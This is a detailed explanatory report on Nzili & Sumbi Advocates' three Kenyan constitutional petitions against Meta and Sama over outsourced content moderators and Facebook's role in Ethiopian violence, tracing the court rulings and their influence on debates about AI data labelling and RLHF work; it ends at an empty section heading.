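# How Nzili &amp; Sumbi Advocates' Kenyan cases influenced the global debate over AI data labour

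## The Kenyan cases and the work behind them

Since 2022 the Nairobi law firm Nzili & Sumbi Advocates has brought three suits in Kenya against Meta, which owns Facebook. Two are on behalf of people who reviewed Facebook posts in Nairobi for Sama, an outsourcing contractor. The third concerns hatred and killing in Ethiopia. All three are constitutional petitions, which directly allege violations of rights in Kenya's constitution. None had come to trial by March 2026, when Toussaint Nothias of New York University surveyed them.

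The main question in the two labour cases is whether a client company such as Meta is responsible for the treatment of workers employed by another firm. AI developers also buy much of their human labour through other firms, so people who study and regulate AI became interested in the dispute about Facebook moderators.

Three kinds of data work come up in that debate. Content moderation means reviewing posts, images and videos and removing those that break a platform's rules. For example, a moderator might take down a reported video in Amharic that calls for killing a neighbour. Data labelling means categorising or describing text, images or video so that an AI system can learn from them, as when a worker watches a clip from camera glasses and marks the cup, the hand and the table. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) comes later in a chatbot's development. A worker reads two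 answers to a question about a child's fever and picks the better one, and the developer trains the model towards the answers people prefer.

The three petitions are about moderation, but Sama also held a separate contract with Meta for labelling, or "annotation". *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims* (Muthoni, 2026) describes a later claim by moderators who also trained Meta's AI on data from Ray-Ban Meta glasses.

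### Who hires, who pays, who sets the pace

The June 2023 ruling by Kenya's Employment and Labour Relations Court in *Arendse & 42 others v Meta Platforms, Inc & 3 others* sets out the sworn statements of both sides, which partly agree. According to Sama, Meta Platforms, Inc. signed an outsourcing agreement with Sama's parent company, which subcontracted the work to its Kenyan subsidiary, Samasource Kenya EPZ Limited (trading as Sama). The subsidiary hired the moderators on written contracts. Sama says this leaves no direct legal relationship between Meta and Sama in Kenya, or between Meta and the moderators.

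Sama recruited the moderators, and it looked well beyond Kenya because those in Nairobi handled posts in many African languages. Mahlet Yilma, an Ethiopian, answered an advertisement in April 2019 for Amharic-speaking call centre agents. Her offer letter said "Content Moderator", a job she did not recognise, and she flew to Nairobi four days after the date on the letter. She says she learned what the work was during training. Sama replies that the letter named the job, that trainers showed recruits samples of the content, and that anyone was free to leave.

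Sama also issued the payslips, but the moderators say their pay came from Meta, which adjusted it for each person's performance. Some told the Associated Press that they earned 60,000 shillings ($414) a month.

No one disputes that the software was Meta's. Moderators worked in a Meta system called SRT, which sent them items one at a time as "tickets", and a Sama vice-president confirmed on oath that they could not do the work outside it. Sama accepts that they also applied Meta's policies and guidelines.

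The two sides disagree about targets. The moderators say that Meta set an average handling time and an accuracy score, that SRT logged everything down to bathroom breaks, and that Sama's managers merely copied the results. Yilma was told to watch the first and last 15 seconds of a video, then decide, keeping her average at 60 seconds or less. She put her daily load at 500 to 1,000 items. Sama says that its own managers tracked the work, that nobody had to decide within 60 seconds, and that it disciplined no one over speed or volume. It adds that Yilma's figures are impossible, since 1,000 items at a minute each would take more than 16 hours. That objection holds only if 60 seconds was the usual time rather than the limit. At 30 seconds each, 1,000 items would take a little over eight hours without breaks. The lower figure of 500 is easier to believe. *In Nairobi’s Silicon Savanna, African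 workers are taking on Big Tech* (Hellerstein, 2023) gives a similar account from a moderator identified as "Wabe", who described 60 to 70 seconds for a decision and hundreds of items in an eight-hour shift.

These details matter legally. If Meta supplied the tool, the rules, the queue and the targets, the contractor's name on the contract is weak evidence of who ran the work. Meta looks more like an ordinary customer if Sama's managers supervised the workers.

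A client company can also change contractors. In 2023 Meta moved the Nairobi moderation work to Majorel, a Luxembourg-based firm now owned by Teleperformance. Sama kept its labelling business, but that also depended on clients. Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026) reports a far larger round of redundancies after Sama tried and failed to keep a Meta workstream.

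### The lawyers

Mercy Mutemi leads the litigation. She told Business Daily in October 2026 that senior lawyers had warned her against opening her own firm at 25. Nzili & Sumbi Advocates announced the first case in *Whistle-blower sues Facebook and agent, Samasource Kenya EPZ Limited, for Human Trafficking* (2022), which lists human rights in the "digital age" among the firm's fields. The announcement also introduces Foxglove, a London legal non-profit that has worked with Facebook moderators in several countries since 2019 and supports the Kenyan cases.

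Mutemi is now also executive director of The Oversight Lab. *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health* (Ngugi, 2026) describes it as a human rights organisation concerned with accountability in Africa's technology sector. In November 2026 the organisation was calling for compensation for data workers, investigations of the companies, and tighter regulation of outsourcing.

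The Oversight Lab, a campaign group, and Nzili & Sumbi, a law firm, are easy to confuse because one person leads both. The Oversight Lab is not a named party in the dismissed moderators' petition or the Ethiopian one. Nzili & Sumbi filed the moderators' petition and acts for the two Ethiopians, while another advocate, Ochiel Dudley, filed for the Ethiopians' Kenyan co-petitioner, the Katiba Institute. In *Meta Platforms, Inc & 2 others v Motaung & 186 others* (2024), Kenya's Court of Appeal lists Mutemi as counsel for the workers in both labour cases at a hearing in May 2024. The legal team may have changed since.

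### The three petitions

Case names need some care, because Nothias's otherwise useful overview puts Motaung's case name on the dismissed moderators' suit and the moderators' case name on the Ethiopian one. The court records give these:

| Case | Filed | Court | Sued |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Motaung v Samasource Kenya EPZ Limited & 2 others*, E071 of 2022 | 10 May 2022 | Employment and Labour Relations Court | Sama, Meta Platforms, Inc., Meta Platforms Ireland |
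| *Arendse & 182 others v Meta Platforms, Inc & 3 others*, E052 of 2023 | 20 March 2023 | Employment and Labour Relations Court | Both Meta companies, Sama, Majorel |
| *Meareg & 2 others v Meta Platforms, Inc*, E541 of 2022 | 14 December 2022 | High Court | Meta Platforms, Inc. |

Daniel Motaung, a South African graduate, took a moderator's job at Sama in 2019 and worked there for about six months. The first video he remembers reviewing was a livestreamed beheading. He helped to start a union, The Alliance, and Sama fired him after he led more than 100 colleagues in collective action, according to a TIME report that MediaWell reproduces. His petition accuses Meta and Sama of human trafficking and forced labour, alleging that Sama lured people to Nairobi with misleading advertisements, including one for "Zulu Speaking Call Centre Agents". It also alleges union-busting, irregular pay, unlawful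 deductions and poor mental health care.

He sued on behalf of himself and more than 240 current and former workers. He wants money, lifelong treatment, an independent human rights audit of the Nairobi office and protection for union organising. Mersie (2022) reported that he also demanded that outsourced moderators get the same health care and pay scale as Meta's own staff. His broadest request is for an order treating the moderators as direct employees of Meta. If granted, this would put the legal value of the whole outsourcing arrangement in doubt.

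Sama answered that it had dismissed Motaung lawfully, and that a foreigner living outside Kenya could not bring such a case, especially on behalf of people he had not named. Meta argued that the court had no jurisdiction over companies that neither reside nor trade in Kenya, and that Kenya's constitution does not bind them. The companies addressed the allegations more directly outside court. Meta told Quartz that it requires its partners to provide "industry-leading" pay, benefits and support and commissions regular independent audits. Sama had already denied underpaying, traumatising or misleading its staff.

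**The dismissed moderators.** On 10 January 2023, Sama's managers told the moderators at a meeting that their jobs would end. Sama first set the last day as 28 February, then moved it to 31 March. The redundancy covered 260 people, including some refugees and many migrants whose permits depended on the job. Sama offered severance pay of 15 days' salary for each year worked, an extra month's salary, a flight home and a year of "wellness" support. The moderators say Sama would pay only if they promised not to disparage the company.

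Kiana Arendse, a South African moderator, and 42 colleagues sued in March. They call the redundancy a sham, staged in retaliation for Motaung's case, and say Meta told Majorel not to hire anyone who had worked at Sama. They describe the contractors as "mere conduits" that shield Meta from liability.

Sama says it chose to leave moderation, where Meta was its only client, to concentrate on labelling images for computer vision. Majorel says it sets its own hiring criteria, was never a party to Motaung's case, and had only acknowledged Yilma's application. Meta says it employed none of the petitioners, had no influence over Sama's redundancies, and may buy services from whoever it likes.

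Sama's evidence about Meta's influence on the dismissals is in some tension with Meta's own. Sama's vice-president swore that the last working day moved to 31 March because Meta asked for time to let the new contractor set up, so Meta's timetable did affect the dismissals. This falls well short of proving retaliation. For that, the petitioners rely mostly on the sequence of events and on what they see as shifting explanations for the job losses.

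*Arendse & 182 others v Meta Platforms, Inc & 3 others*, an April 2023 ruling by Kenya's Employment and Labour Relations Court, sets out the petitioners' demands. They ask for their jobs back, a year's gross salary for unfair dismissal, lifelong treatment, and a backdated salary of 400,000 shillings a month, more than six times the pay some of them reported. They also want the same mental health support in Nairobi as at Meta's offices in California and Dublin, for as long as Meta uses Sama for moderation "and all data annotation work". The reference to data annotation extends the claim beyond Facebook posts to AI labour.

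In August 2023 the two sides entered mediation, with 21 days to settle. Kenya's former chief justice Willy Mutunga was due to preside. The talks collapsed on 16 October, and the case went back to court. The moderators' lawyers said that Meta had ignored requests for compensation and mental health care, and Mutemi told the press that "the respondents were buying time and not being genuine". That accusation is hard to check because the talks were confidential.

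**Meareg, Tekle and the Katiba Institute.** This petition is about what Facebook's algorithms promote. In October 2021 a Facebook page with 50,000 followers posted a photograph of Meareg Amare, a Tigrayan chemistry professor at Bahir Dar University in Ethiopia, with false accusations against him. Commenters called for him to be killed. Gunmen shot him outside his home on 3 November (Gathimba, 2026, *Meta Returns to Kenya’s High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia*). His son Abrham Meareg had reported the posts to Facebook. Fisseha Tekle, a legal adviser at Amnesty International, says that false posts about him have made it unsafe for him to go home. The Katiba Institute, which litigates to enforce Kenya's constitution, joined their petition in the public interest.

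In their petition, Meareg and Tekle (2022) argue that Facebook ranks posts by the reactions it expects them to draw, that incitement draws many, and that Meta knew this but kept the system because changing it would reduce its revenue. They want Meta to apologise, stop recommending such content, and train its systems in the local languages of the countries moderated from Nairobi. They also attribute the harm partly to working conditions. They say that Nairobi had too few moderators, with seconds for each decision and little support, and they ask for an adequate number "working in a fair working environment".

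Meta has replied that it is not registered in Kenya and that Facebook's terms of service require disputes to be heard in American courts. It also told the court that Sama stopped moderating in March 2023, three months after the petition.

### Sorting out the numbers

The best figure for the number of moderators in the second labour case is 183, though press reports range from 43 to about 190. Forty-three people filed the case, and others joined on 13 April 2023. The April ruling says that 183 more joined, but it lists only 183 petitioners in all, with one name appearing twice, and the case title gives the same total. TechCabal's *Meta’s ex-content moderators seek $1.6 billion in compensation in Kenya* gives 187, which matches the number of respondents in Meta's appeal, "Motaung & 186 others", but those include Motaung and Sama.

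TechCabal and Hellerstein both give a figure of $1.6 billion for the moderators' case, but the petition contains no such total. Its fixed damages are 50 million shillings per moderator, plus 1 million for each one Majorel turned away. For 183 people that is at most 9.3 billion shillings, or about $64 million at the Associated Press's exchange rate, and for all 260 it is about $92 million. Back pay and treatment would increase the total, but probably not by the factor of more than fifteen needed to reach $1.6 billion.

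The claim for billions comes from the Ethiopian case, in which Meareg and Tekle ask for a victims' fund of 250 billion shillings and a second fund of 50 billion for Facebook users in Kenya who saw sponsored posts containing incitement or hate speech. Together the funds were worth roughly $2.4 billion at the December 2022 exchange rate, the figure that CIVICUS's *The algorithm increases harmful content’s reach* gives. Nothias also correctly links the $1.6 billion to this case, but that sum would be about 200 billion shillings, and neither fund is that size.

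### The psychiatric evidence

The best-known figure from the litigation comes from medical examinations. News Central's *Former Facebook Moderators in Kenya Sue Over Mental Health* reports that psychiatrist Ian Kanyanya examined 140 of the petitioners about a year after they had stopped moderating. Many still showed signs of post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) and major depression. The findings went to the labour court as evidence for the moderators, though some headlines presented them as a new lawsuit.

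The Washington Examiner's *At least 140 Kenyans sue Meta over practices that caused ‘severe PTSD’*, relying on the Guardian, makes the stronger claim that more than 140 of about 190 moderators had a diagnosis of "severe PTSD" or another disorder. The two accounts are consistent if Kanyanya diagnosed nearly everyone he saw. That is plausible in a group that already complained of nightmares, flashbacks and panic attacks, though not all 140 necessarily had severe PTSD.

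This is strong evidence of illness among the petitioners, because a psychiatrist saw them in person and symptoms that last a year are more than a passing reaction to a bad job. It is weaker evidence about the cause. The petitioners were suing for damages and were examined for that purpose, and the published figures include no comparison group or record of their health before they joined. Some had lived through war, and Wabe had been imprisoned and tortured in Ethiopia before he first opened SRT. Nobody can tell from 140 litigants how common PTSD is among moderators elsewhere.

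Sama denies that the work caused the complaints. It says moderators could blur, mute or remove the colour from what they watched, and had medical insurance and access to counsellors at all hours. The moderators answer that blurring led to mistakes and slowed them down, and that the counsellors were not psychiatrists. Sama also says that it assessed every recruit's resilience before they started and let those who failed drop out. If it did, that may weaken its defence, because illness in people who had passed the test a few years earlier is stronger evidence against the job than illness in people who were never tested.

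## What the Kenyan courts decided and which claims followed

Since 2022 Kenyan judges have spent most of their time on whether Meta can be sued in Kenya. In all three cases, Meta has argued that a company based in America or Ireland, with no registered presence in Kenya, is not subject to Kenya's courts or constitution. Meta has failed to get any of the cases dismissed on that ground, but mostly because the judges thought the argument depended on facts they had not yet heard, not because they agreed with the workers.

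### Motaung's case: a narrow escape

The Employment and Labour Relations Court gave the first ruling, *Motaung v Samasource Kenya EPZ Limited t/a Sama & 2 others* (2023), on 6 February 2023. Justice Jacob Gakeri declined to remove Meta from the case but wrote that the court was "not satisfied that it has assumed jurisdiction" over the company. Press reports and later summaries often treat the ruling as a decision that Meta can be sued in Kenya, but it was narrower than that, and parts of it went against Daniel Motaung.

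The difficulty was how Meta had received the court papers. Someone who sues a foreign company normally needs the court's permission, called leave, to deliver the papers abroad. Motaung had not asked for leave, but had given the papers to a Nairobi law firm that said it acted for Meta. He argued that Meta did business in Kenya anyway, because it sold advertisements and paid tax there. Gakeri held that Motaung had to prove this and that pages printed from the internet did not prove it. He also observed that, according to the documents, Sama was the employer.

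The judge kept Meta in the case because its dealings with Sama had to be established by evidence, which nobody had yet presented. Dismissing the claim could leave important questions unanswered for Motaung, while an order for costs could compensate Meta for staying in the case. So he gave Motaung a chance to serve the papers properly.

Nothias reads the ruling more generously, saying that Motaung's lawyers persuaded Judge Gakeri that Meta was a party to the employment contract. The ruling does not support this. The passage Nothias quotes about Meta's products in Kenya is Gakeri's summary of Motaung's argument, and Gakeri left the question of the contract for trial.

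In January 2024, 20 months after Motaung filed his petition, Gakeri granted him leave to serve it on Meta abroad, finding this "a proper case" for doing so. Motaung's lawyers then sent the papers by courier and email. The decision did not address who had employed Motaung or how they had treated him.

### The "true employer" ruling of June 2023

The dismissed moderators' case moved faster because they asked at the start for leave to serve Meta abroad. On 20 March 2023 Justice Nduma Nderi allowed them to serve the company in California and Ireland, and froze the redundancies before hearing from Meta. A month later he rejected Meta's objection to the court's jurisdiction. He said the dispute arose from employment in Kenya and that it made no difference whether the alleged violations took place in a physical or virtual space.

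Nderi then went on leave, and Justice Byram Ongaya decided whether the freeze should continue until trial. His ruling of 2 June 2023, *Arendse & 42 others v Meta Platforms, Inc & 3 others*, made the litigation famous. In it, he described Meta as the moderators' "primary or principal" employer.

Ongaya started from Kenya's Employment Act, which defines an employer as anyone who has entered into a contract of service, including that person's "agent, foreman, manager or factor". He added a test from the 2006 English appeal decision *Cable & Wireless v Muscat*. Under that test, an employment contract consists of a duty to provide paid work and a duty to perform it, coupled with control, whether the wages come directly or through somebody else.

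The judge then examined each company's role. Meta owned the work, supplied the software and the rules, measured performance and provided the money. Sama recruited and trained the workers, gave them a workplace and acted as a personnel department. He concluded that Meta was the main employer and that Sama was its agent, which under the Act made Sama an employer as well.

This reasoning is not limited to Facebook posts, so people who label images for an AI developer could make the same argument if they work in the developer's own software, follow its instructions and have their pace measured by it.

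The finding also meant that the redundancies were not justified. In Kenyan law, a job is redundant when it has become superfluous. If Meta was the employer, the jobs were plainly not superfluous, because Facebook still needed moderators and Majorel was about to supply them. Sama's decision to leave moderation could have made the jobs superfluous if Sama alone were the employer.

Ongaya applied health and safety law in a similar way. He treated Meta as the owner of a "digital workspace", bound by Kenya's Occupational Safety and Health Act of 2007. He also noted that Sama, by providing counsellors, had itself accepted that the work was hazardous.

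The ruling's weak point is how much the judge inferred from the absence of the outsourcing contract. None of the companies produced it, so he could not tell how it divided an employer's duties between them. He contrasted this with *Opige & 4 others v Bollore Africa Logistics* (2022), in which the court had seen the outsourcing agreement and held that the contractor was the sole employer. He also accepted that Meta could outsource recruitment, personnel management and office space, so long as it could show who was responsible for what. A client company that had a careful contract and disclosed it might therefore do better on much the same facts.

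Other case law was less helpful to the moderators. Ongaya quoted a 2013 Kenyan decision in which the judge said that control of the work was no longer conclusive and that the documents and the method of payment were critical. One moderator's offer letter named no employer, but a Sama director had signed her contract extension. Ongaya thought Sama had signed as Meta's agent. Four months earlier, Gakeri, a judge of the same court, had leaned the other way and taken a contract with Sama at face value, at least provisionally. Neither judge had tried the question of who employed the moderators.

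### What happened to the orders

Ongaya granted nearly everything the moderators asked for. Until trial, Meta and Sama could not carry out the redundancies or worsen anyone's terms, and contracts about to expire would continue. Meta could not send the work to Majorel or any other agent unless the moderators kept their jobs. The companies had to provide proper medical, psychiatric and psychological care in place of "wellness counselling" and put the migrants' immigration papers in order. They could not retaliate or reject applicants for having worked at Sama. Ongaya also told five interested parties, none of which had appeared in court, to report on gaps in the law on digital work.

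The June ruling contains no separate order to pay the moderators, though reports often mention one. Wages were due because the contracts were still in force, which left the companies more room to argue about what they owed.

The companies did not pay, and the moderators asked the court to hold Meta in contempt for defying its order. According to Reuters' *Kenya judge finds Meta is not in contempt of court* (2023), Nderi refused on 7 December. He found that Meta had not "deliberately and contemptuously" breached the order to pay, and that the companies had done things "which they thought were lawful".

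The Court of Appeal decided the appeals on 20 September 2024, in two judgments by the same three judges. Meta lost the better-known one, *Meta Platforms, Inc & 2 others v Motaung & 186 others*. Its lawyers had again argued that Meta has no presence in Kenya, real or virtual, and that the moderators worked for Sama. The judges held that each of these points needed evidence, because whether Meta does business virtually in Kenya and whether the alleged violations happened there are questions of fact. A court should strike out only hopeless claims, and the judges found that these were not hopeless.

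They also approved Nderi's decision to extend the original freeze of March 2023 beyond the usual 14 days, because courts hearing constitutional petitions have wide powers to protect rights while a case is pending. By then this was of little practical use to the moderators, because the freeze was to last only until a judge ruled on their application, and Ongaya had done so 15 months earlier.

The moderators lost in the other judgment, *Samasource EPZ Limited t/a Sama v Meta Platforms, Incorporated & 186 others* (2024), which decided three appeals against Ongaya's ruling. Muthoni (2024), in *Loss and win for Meta and moderators*, reports that the judges lifted the orders, finding that Ongaya had been wrong to bar redundancies indefinitely and unfair in making orders about the contracts before hearing the companies' side. The companies had filed evidence and arguments before Ongaya ruled, so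 the judges presumably meant that there had been no trial. NTV Kenya's *Court of Appeal rules Meta can be sued in Kenyan courts* similarly reports their objection that Ongaya had issued final orders at a preliminary stage.

NTV Kenya mentions this second judgment only in the last sentence of its report, and Nothias's overview, which calls the day's outcome a significant blow to Meta, omits it.

In the judgment that went against Meta, the appeal judges wrote that whether Meta employed the moderators "is an issue of fact which ought to be reserved for the hearing". Ongaya's "true employer" finding is therefore only a provisional view of who employs outsourced moderators under Kenyan law, and the orders based on it are no longer in force. Other lawyers can still use Ongaya's reasoning in their arguments.

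The orders had achieved little while they lasted. The moderators went without pay, and the restriction on using Majorel lost most of its purpose once the company was moderating from Ghana. Both sides clearly acted on only one part of the orders, Ongaya's encouragement to try mediation, and the talks failed.

### How a review centre brought an Ethiopian case to Nairobi

Ethiopian gunmen killed Abrham Meareg's father in Ethiopia after posts by Facebook users there, so Meta had good reason to question a Kenyan court's jurisdiction. Besides its points about Delaware registration and the terms of service, Meta argued that a Kenyan order could not take effect on an algorithm run from outside Kenya. It also invoked "constitutional avoidance", the principle that a court should not decide a constitutional question if it can settle the dispute on another basis, in this case the contract between Facebook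 and its users.

The petitioners answered by pointing to the Nairobi review centre, where moderators handled posts in Amharic from Ethiopia. They said that if Facebook left up the posts about Meareg's father, the failure to remove them took place in Kenya, even though the killing did not.

In November 2023, Nzili & Sumbi's two clients drew on the labour litigation when they told the High Court that Meta had employees moderating content in Kenya. They said the labour court had "conclusively held" this in the dismissed moderators' case. The influence is clearly documented here, because the same lawyers used a ruling from one petition to support another. The ruling was only interim, so "conclusively" was too strong even then, and ten months later the Court of Appeal lifted the orders.

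On 3 April 2025, the High Court refused to strike out the petition in *Meareg & 2 others v Meta Platforms, INC* (2025). The petition concerned "acts or omissions" by moderators based in Kenya that may have affected human rights beyond its borders, so the judge held that it fell within the court's power to decide whether someone has violated the bill of rights. On this reasoning, it was enough that the moderators were in Kenya, whoever employed them. The judge also rejected constitutional avoidance and held that the petition deserved a hearing on the merits.

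The petitioners still have a great deal to prove. The judge did not find that anyone in Nairobi saw the posts, or that Meta is responsible for a contractor's failure to remove them. Article 19, a free-expression group that joined the case as an interested party, had asked the court to consider Meta's responsibility for outsourced moderation, so the central issue in the labour cases will come up in this case too.

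Under the ruling, when a client company sends work to a cheaper country, that country's courts may be able to hear claims about harm the work causes, including harm to people who live elsewhere. But the petition concerns posts from the years when moderators in Nairobi reviewed them, and the same argument would not cover posts that moderators in Accra reviewed later.

### Where the three cases stand

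Both labour cases are before the same judge, Nderi, who was due to give rulings on 12 February 2026. The court adjourned without setting a new date, as Capital News reported in *Delay in Meta Moderators Case Sparks Outcry from Petitioners* (2026). The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, which republished the story, described the postponement as "delaying trial", so these were probably pre-trial rulings, not final judgments. The petitioners said they might ask the Chief Justice to step in. No ruling appears to have followed, and in mid-November Ngugi was still reporting on an unresolved dispute.

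According to Gathimba, the Ethiopian case was due back in the High Court on 12 November 2026, more than 19 months after the judge allowed it to proceed. None of the three petitions is known to have reached a judgment on its merits. Nobody has won damages, and no court has decided after a trial who employed the moderators.

### Ghana

Meta's African moderation work moved from Nairobi to Accra, where Majorel employed about 150 people. In April 2025 the Guardian reported that some of them blamed the job for depression, anxiety, insomnia and drug use. Foxglove, the London group behind the Kenyan cases, was preparing two claims with a Ghanaian law firm, Agency Seven Seven, one over psychological injury to moderators and the other over a moderator from East Africa who had lost his job after attempting suicide. Teleperformance, Majorel's owner, disputed the allegations and said it told applicants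 what the work involved and provided psychological support.

The moderators' lawyers were still preparing the claims, although some outlets wrote that the moderators had already sued. The claims are best counted as threatened litigation until a court and a case number appear.

The connection to Kenya is still close. Foxglove is involved in both countries, the work came from the same client, and the complaints about trauma and poor support are nearly identical. But the Kenyan petitions rely on constitutional rights, while Agency Seven Seven was considering a personal injury claim, which would test whether Ghanaian law protects workers from psychological harm as it does from physical harm. Kenyan rulings do not bind Ghana's courts, though judges in common-law countries read one another's decisions. A Ghanaian lawyer could cite Ongaya's reasoning on control, but would have to acknowledge what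 happened to his orders on appeal.

The move also shows a weakness in suing country by country. Whatever Meta's reasons for choosing Accra, the workers there had to start again with new lawyers under different law while those in Nairobi were still arguing over jurisdiction.

### The August 2026 claim in Kenya

In the newest Kenyan claim, filed in August 2026, 30 former moderators sued Meta and Sama for 3.6 billion shillings, as Muthoni reported. Part of the claim directly concerns their AI training work on footage from Meta's smart glasses. One of the moderators, identified only as MAE, accuses the companies of abuse and intimidation, and of dismissing anyone who did not comply.

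Divided equally, the sum is 120 million shillings each, more than double the 50 million in fixed damages that each dismissed moderator seeks in the 2023 petition.

It is not clear who represents the 30, so the claim cannot simply be credited to Nzili & Sumbi. The earlier cases probably played some part in the decision to sue, since the defendants are the same two companies in the same country, but confirming this would require the lawyers' names or the rulings they cite. The smart-glasses work matters more for the wider debate because, if the claim reaches trial, a Kenyan judge will have to consider whether a client company is responsible for people who train its AI, which Ongaya's reasoning implied but did not decide.

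### Claims in America and Europe

The closest American parallel involves Scale AI, a company that supplies AI developers with labelled data and human ratings. In January 2025 a group of its contract workers sued in a federal court in California, saying that writing and assessing prompts about violence and abuse had harmed them psychologically. Other workers had already sued over pay and their classification as independent contractors.

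The injuries sound very similar to those in Nairobi, but the Scale workers are suing the intermediary and asking the court to treat them as its employees, while the Kenyan moderators want to hold the intermediary's client liable. The American claims also rest on American employment law and have no evident link to the Kenyan lawyers or rulings.

In January 2024 a Barcelona court accepted that a moderator's work for a contractor that reviewed Facebook and Instagram posts had caused his mental illness. No Kenyan court has made such a finding after a trial. The moderator won his case under ordinary Spanish rules on workplace injury.

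Moderators in other countries had brought similar claims before the Kenyan cases. Selena Scola, who had moderated Facebook posts in California through an outsourcing firm, sued Facebook in 2018. Chris Gray, a former moderator in Dublin, brought a claim in Ireland the following year. In 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle Scola's case, which covered more than 10,000 current and former moderators in four American states. Each was to receive at least $1,000, with more for those who had a diagnosis.

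Facebook paid the American moderators in a settlement without admitting wrongdoing, so no judge ruled on whether it was responsible for workers hired by its contractors. Motaung filed his petition two years later. The moderators in Kenya have since obtained a ruling on that question, but it did not last, and they have received no money.

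## How the cases entered research on hidden AI labour

Researchers were writing about hidden digital labour before anyone sued in Nairobi. In *Ghost Work* (2019), the anthropologist Mary Gray and the computer scientist Siddharth Suri used the term "ghost work" for human labour that keeps digital services running while users assume that software does everything. They mainly studied people in America and India who did small tasks through online platforms. Sarah Roberts had earlier written a 2014 thesis on people who moderate content for a living. She defined their job as "the organized practice of screening user-generated content", a definition that Pidoux, Tighanimine and colleagues still quote in *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* (2026).

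Researchers had already documented this kind of work, but the Kenyan cases added evidence that others could check. Roberts gave her interviewees pseudonyms, whereas Motaung, Arendse and Yilma made their allegations under their own names. Sama answered in sworn statements, some of which helped the moderators. The cases also turned a moral complaint into a legal question about who employed the workers. Gray and Suri's platform workers usually had no employer on paper, but the Nairobi moderators were employed by Sama and asked a court to recognise Meta as their employer too.

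The litigation gave researchers fewer internal documents than they might have hoped for, because the companies did not produce their outsourcing agreement. Journalists and, later, workers who demanded their own files provided more revealing documents.

### From Facebook posts to ChatGPT

Sama links the cases to chatbots. While its moderators in Nairobi were reviewing Facebook posts, other employees there were labelling text for OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. In *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour*, Perrigo (2023) reconstructed the project from hundreds of pages of internal documents and interviews with four of the workers.

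OpenAI began sending Sama passages to label in November 2021, under three contracts worth about $200,000 in total. Some passages described child abuse, torture or suicide in graphic detail. About three dozen people worked in three teams, one each for sexual abuse, hate speech and violence. Workers said they had to label 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, while Sama said it was 70. OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour, and the workers took home between $1.32 and $2 an hour.

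Sama ended the project eight months early. It says it withdrew because OpenAI, in a separate pilot, had asked for images in illegal categories. Sama had already delivered 1,400 images, and a billing document listed some of them as child sexual abuse. OpenAI blames a miscommunication and says it never wanted such images and did not open them. But the four workers told Perrigo that managers had attributed the withdrawal to TIME's exposé of Sama's Facebook moderation, published on 14 February 2022. Three days later, Sama's chief executive told senior colleagues that the OpenAI work would wind down.

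Both explanations may be true, but the lawsuits cannot have been the cause, because Motaung did not file the first one until May. If the workers are right, press coverage of Facebook moderation helped to end a chatbot project.

In January 2023 Sama announced that it was leaving both moderation and language work. Perrigo's article on OpenAI came out eight days later, as the Facebook moderators were losing their jobs. The moderators and the workers described in the article had a common employer and very similar complaints, and from then on journalists and campaigners increasingly treated them as one workforce.

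### What the labels were for

OpenAI confirmed that the Kenyan labels helped build a tool that detects toxic text. Workers read passages and marked what kind of abuse, if any, each contained, and the detector learned from many of these examples. OpenAI built the detector into ChatGPT to catch harmful answers before users saw them. It also said the work helped remove toxic material from training data.

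Training a toxicity filter is different from RLHF, which trains a chatbot on people's choices between its answers. A filter blocks an answer, whereas RLHF changes which answers the chatbot tends to give. The risk to workers also differs, because people who train a toxicity filter have to read toxic text all day, while people who compare answers may spend much of their time on recipes or homework.

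None of Nzili & Sumbi's three lawsuits concerns RLHF. The August 2026 claim involves AI training on footage from smart glasses, but the firm's role in that claim is unclear.

The debate often blurs these differences. *Kenyan moderators behind ChatGPT want parliament to probe OpenAI, Sama over exploitation* (Musau, 2023) used "moderators" for people who had labelled text for a filter. OpenAI also blurred them when it described data annotation as a way to "collect human feedback". Conversely, *In Kenya's slums, they're doing our digital dirty work* (Cockerell, 2025) applied the phrase "hidden human supply chain that trains AI" to a woman who used to work for Meta through a contractor.

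That description has some basis. Pidoux and colleagues point out that moderators' decisions produce structured data, which platforms use to train automatic detection systems. They also argue that language models reuse moderators' work because developers train them on social media posts. This argument is weaker, since a model can learn from a post without learning from the moderator's decision to leave it up.

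Who controlled the work matters more than the type of label in deciding who the employer is. One Sama labeller asked OpenAI's researchers whether a story with ambiguous consent counted as sexual violence. This suggests that OpenAI decided what the labels meant, much as Meta wrote the moderators' rules. However, OpenAI says it set no productivity targets and left pay and mental health care to Sama. A judge who applied Ongaya's reasoning might therefore find OpenAI a less obvious employer than Meta.

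### The petition to parliament

In July 2023, four people who had worked on the project petitioned Kenya's National Assembly. Nairobi News' *ChatGPT trainers want Parliament to probe exposure to harmful content* names them as Richard Mwaura Mathenge, Mophat Okinyi, Alex Mwaura and Bill Mulinya. They asked MPs to investigate the contractors and the labour ministry, protect outsourced workers in the Employment Act, and recognise exposure to harmful content as an occupational hazard in law.

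They also said they had received no psychosocial support and had developed PTSD, depression and other illnesses. The four workers who spoke to Perrigo made a weaker claim about support, saying that counselling existed but was rare and unhelpful. Sama told Perrigo that licensed therapists were available at any time.

Truthout's *Kenyan Workers Who Trained ChatGPT Demand Govt Investigate Work Conditions* quotes Mutemi of Nzili & Sumbi, under the name Mercy Sumbi, as writing that "we have filed a petition" on the workers' behalf. ITWeb Africa's *OpenAI responds to Kenya’s ‘toxic work’ petition* reports that Foxglove, a London group, also backed the petition. Mutemi and Foxglove, who were behind the Facebook cases, now criticised OpenAI's outsourcing as well, this time before parliament.

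Privacy International's headline, *Kenyan content moderators sue over working conditions*, wrongly presents the petition as a lawsuit. The four workers had not sued either company when Nairobi News reported on them. The confusion is understandable, because Kenyan lawyers also call a constitutional lawsuit a petition.

Parliament's response to the petition is unknown. The National Assembly of Kenya's *Petitions Tracker 2026* (2026) has no entry for it among the petitions presented up to 23 November 2023, four months after the workers went to parliament. By contrast, the Speaker presented a petition to ban TikTok in August 2023, a committee reported on it in September 2024, and the House adopted the report in February 2026.

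### The union and the Data Workers' Inquiry

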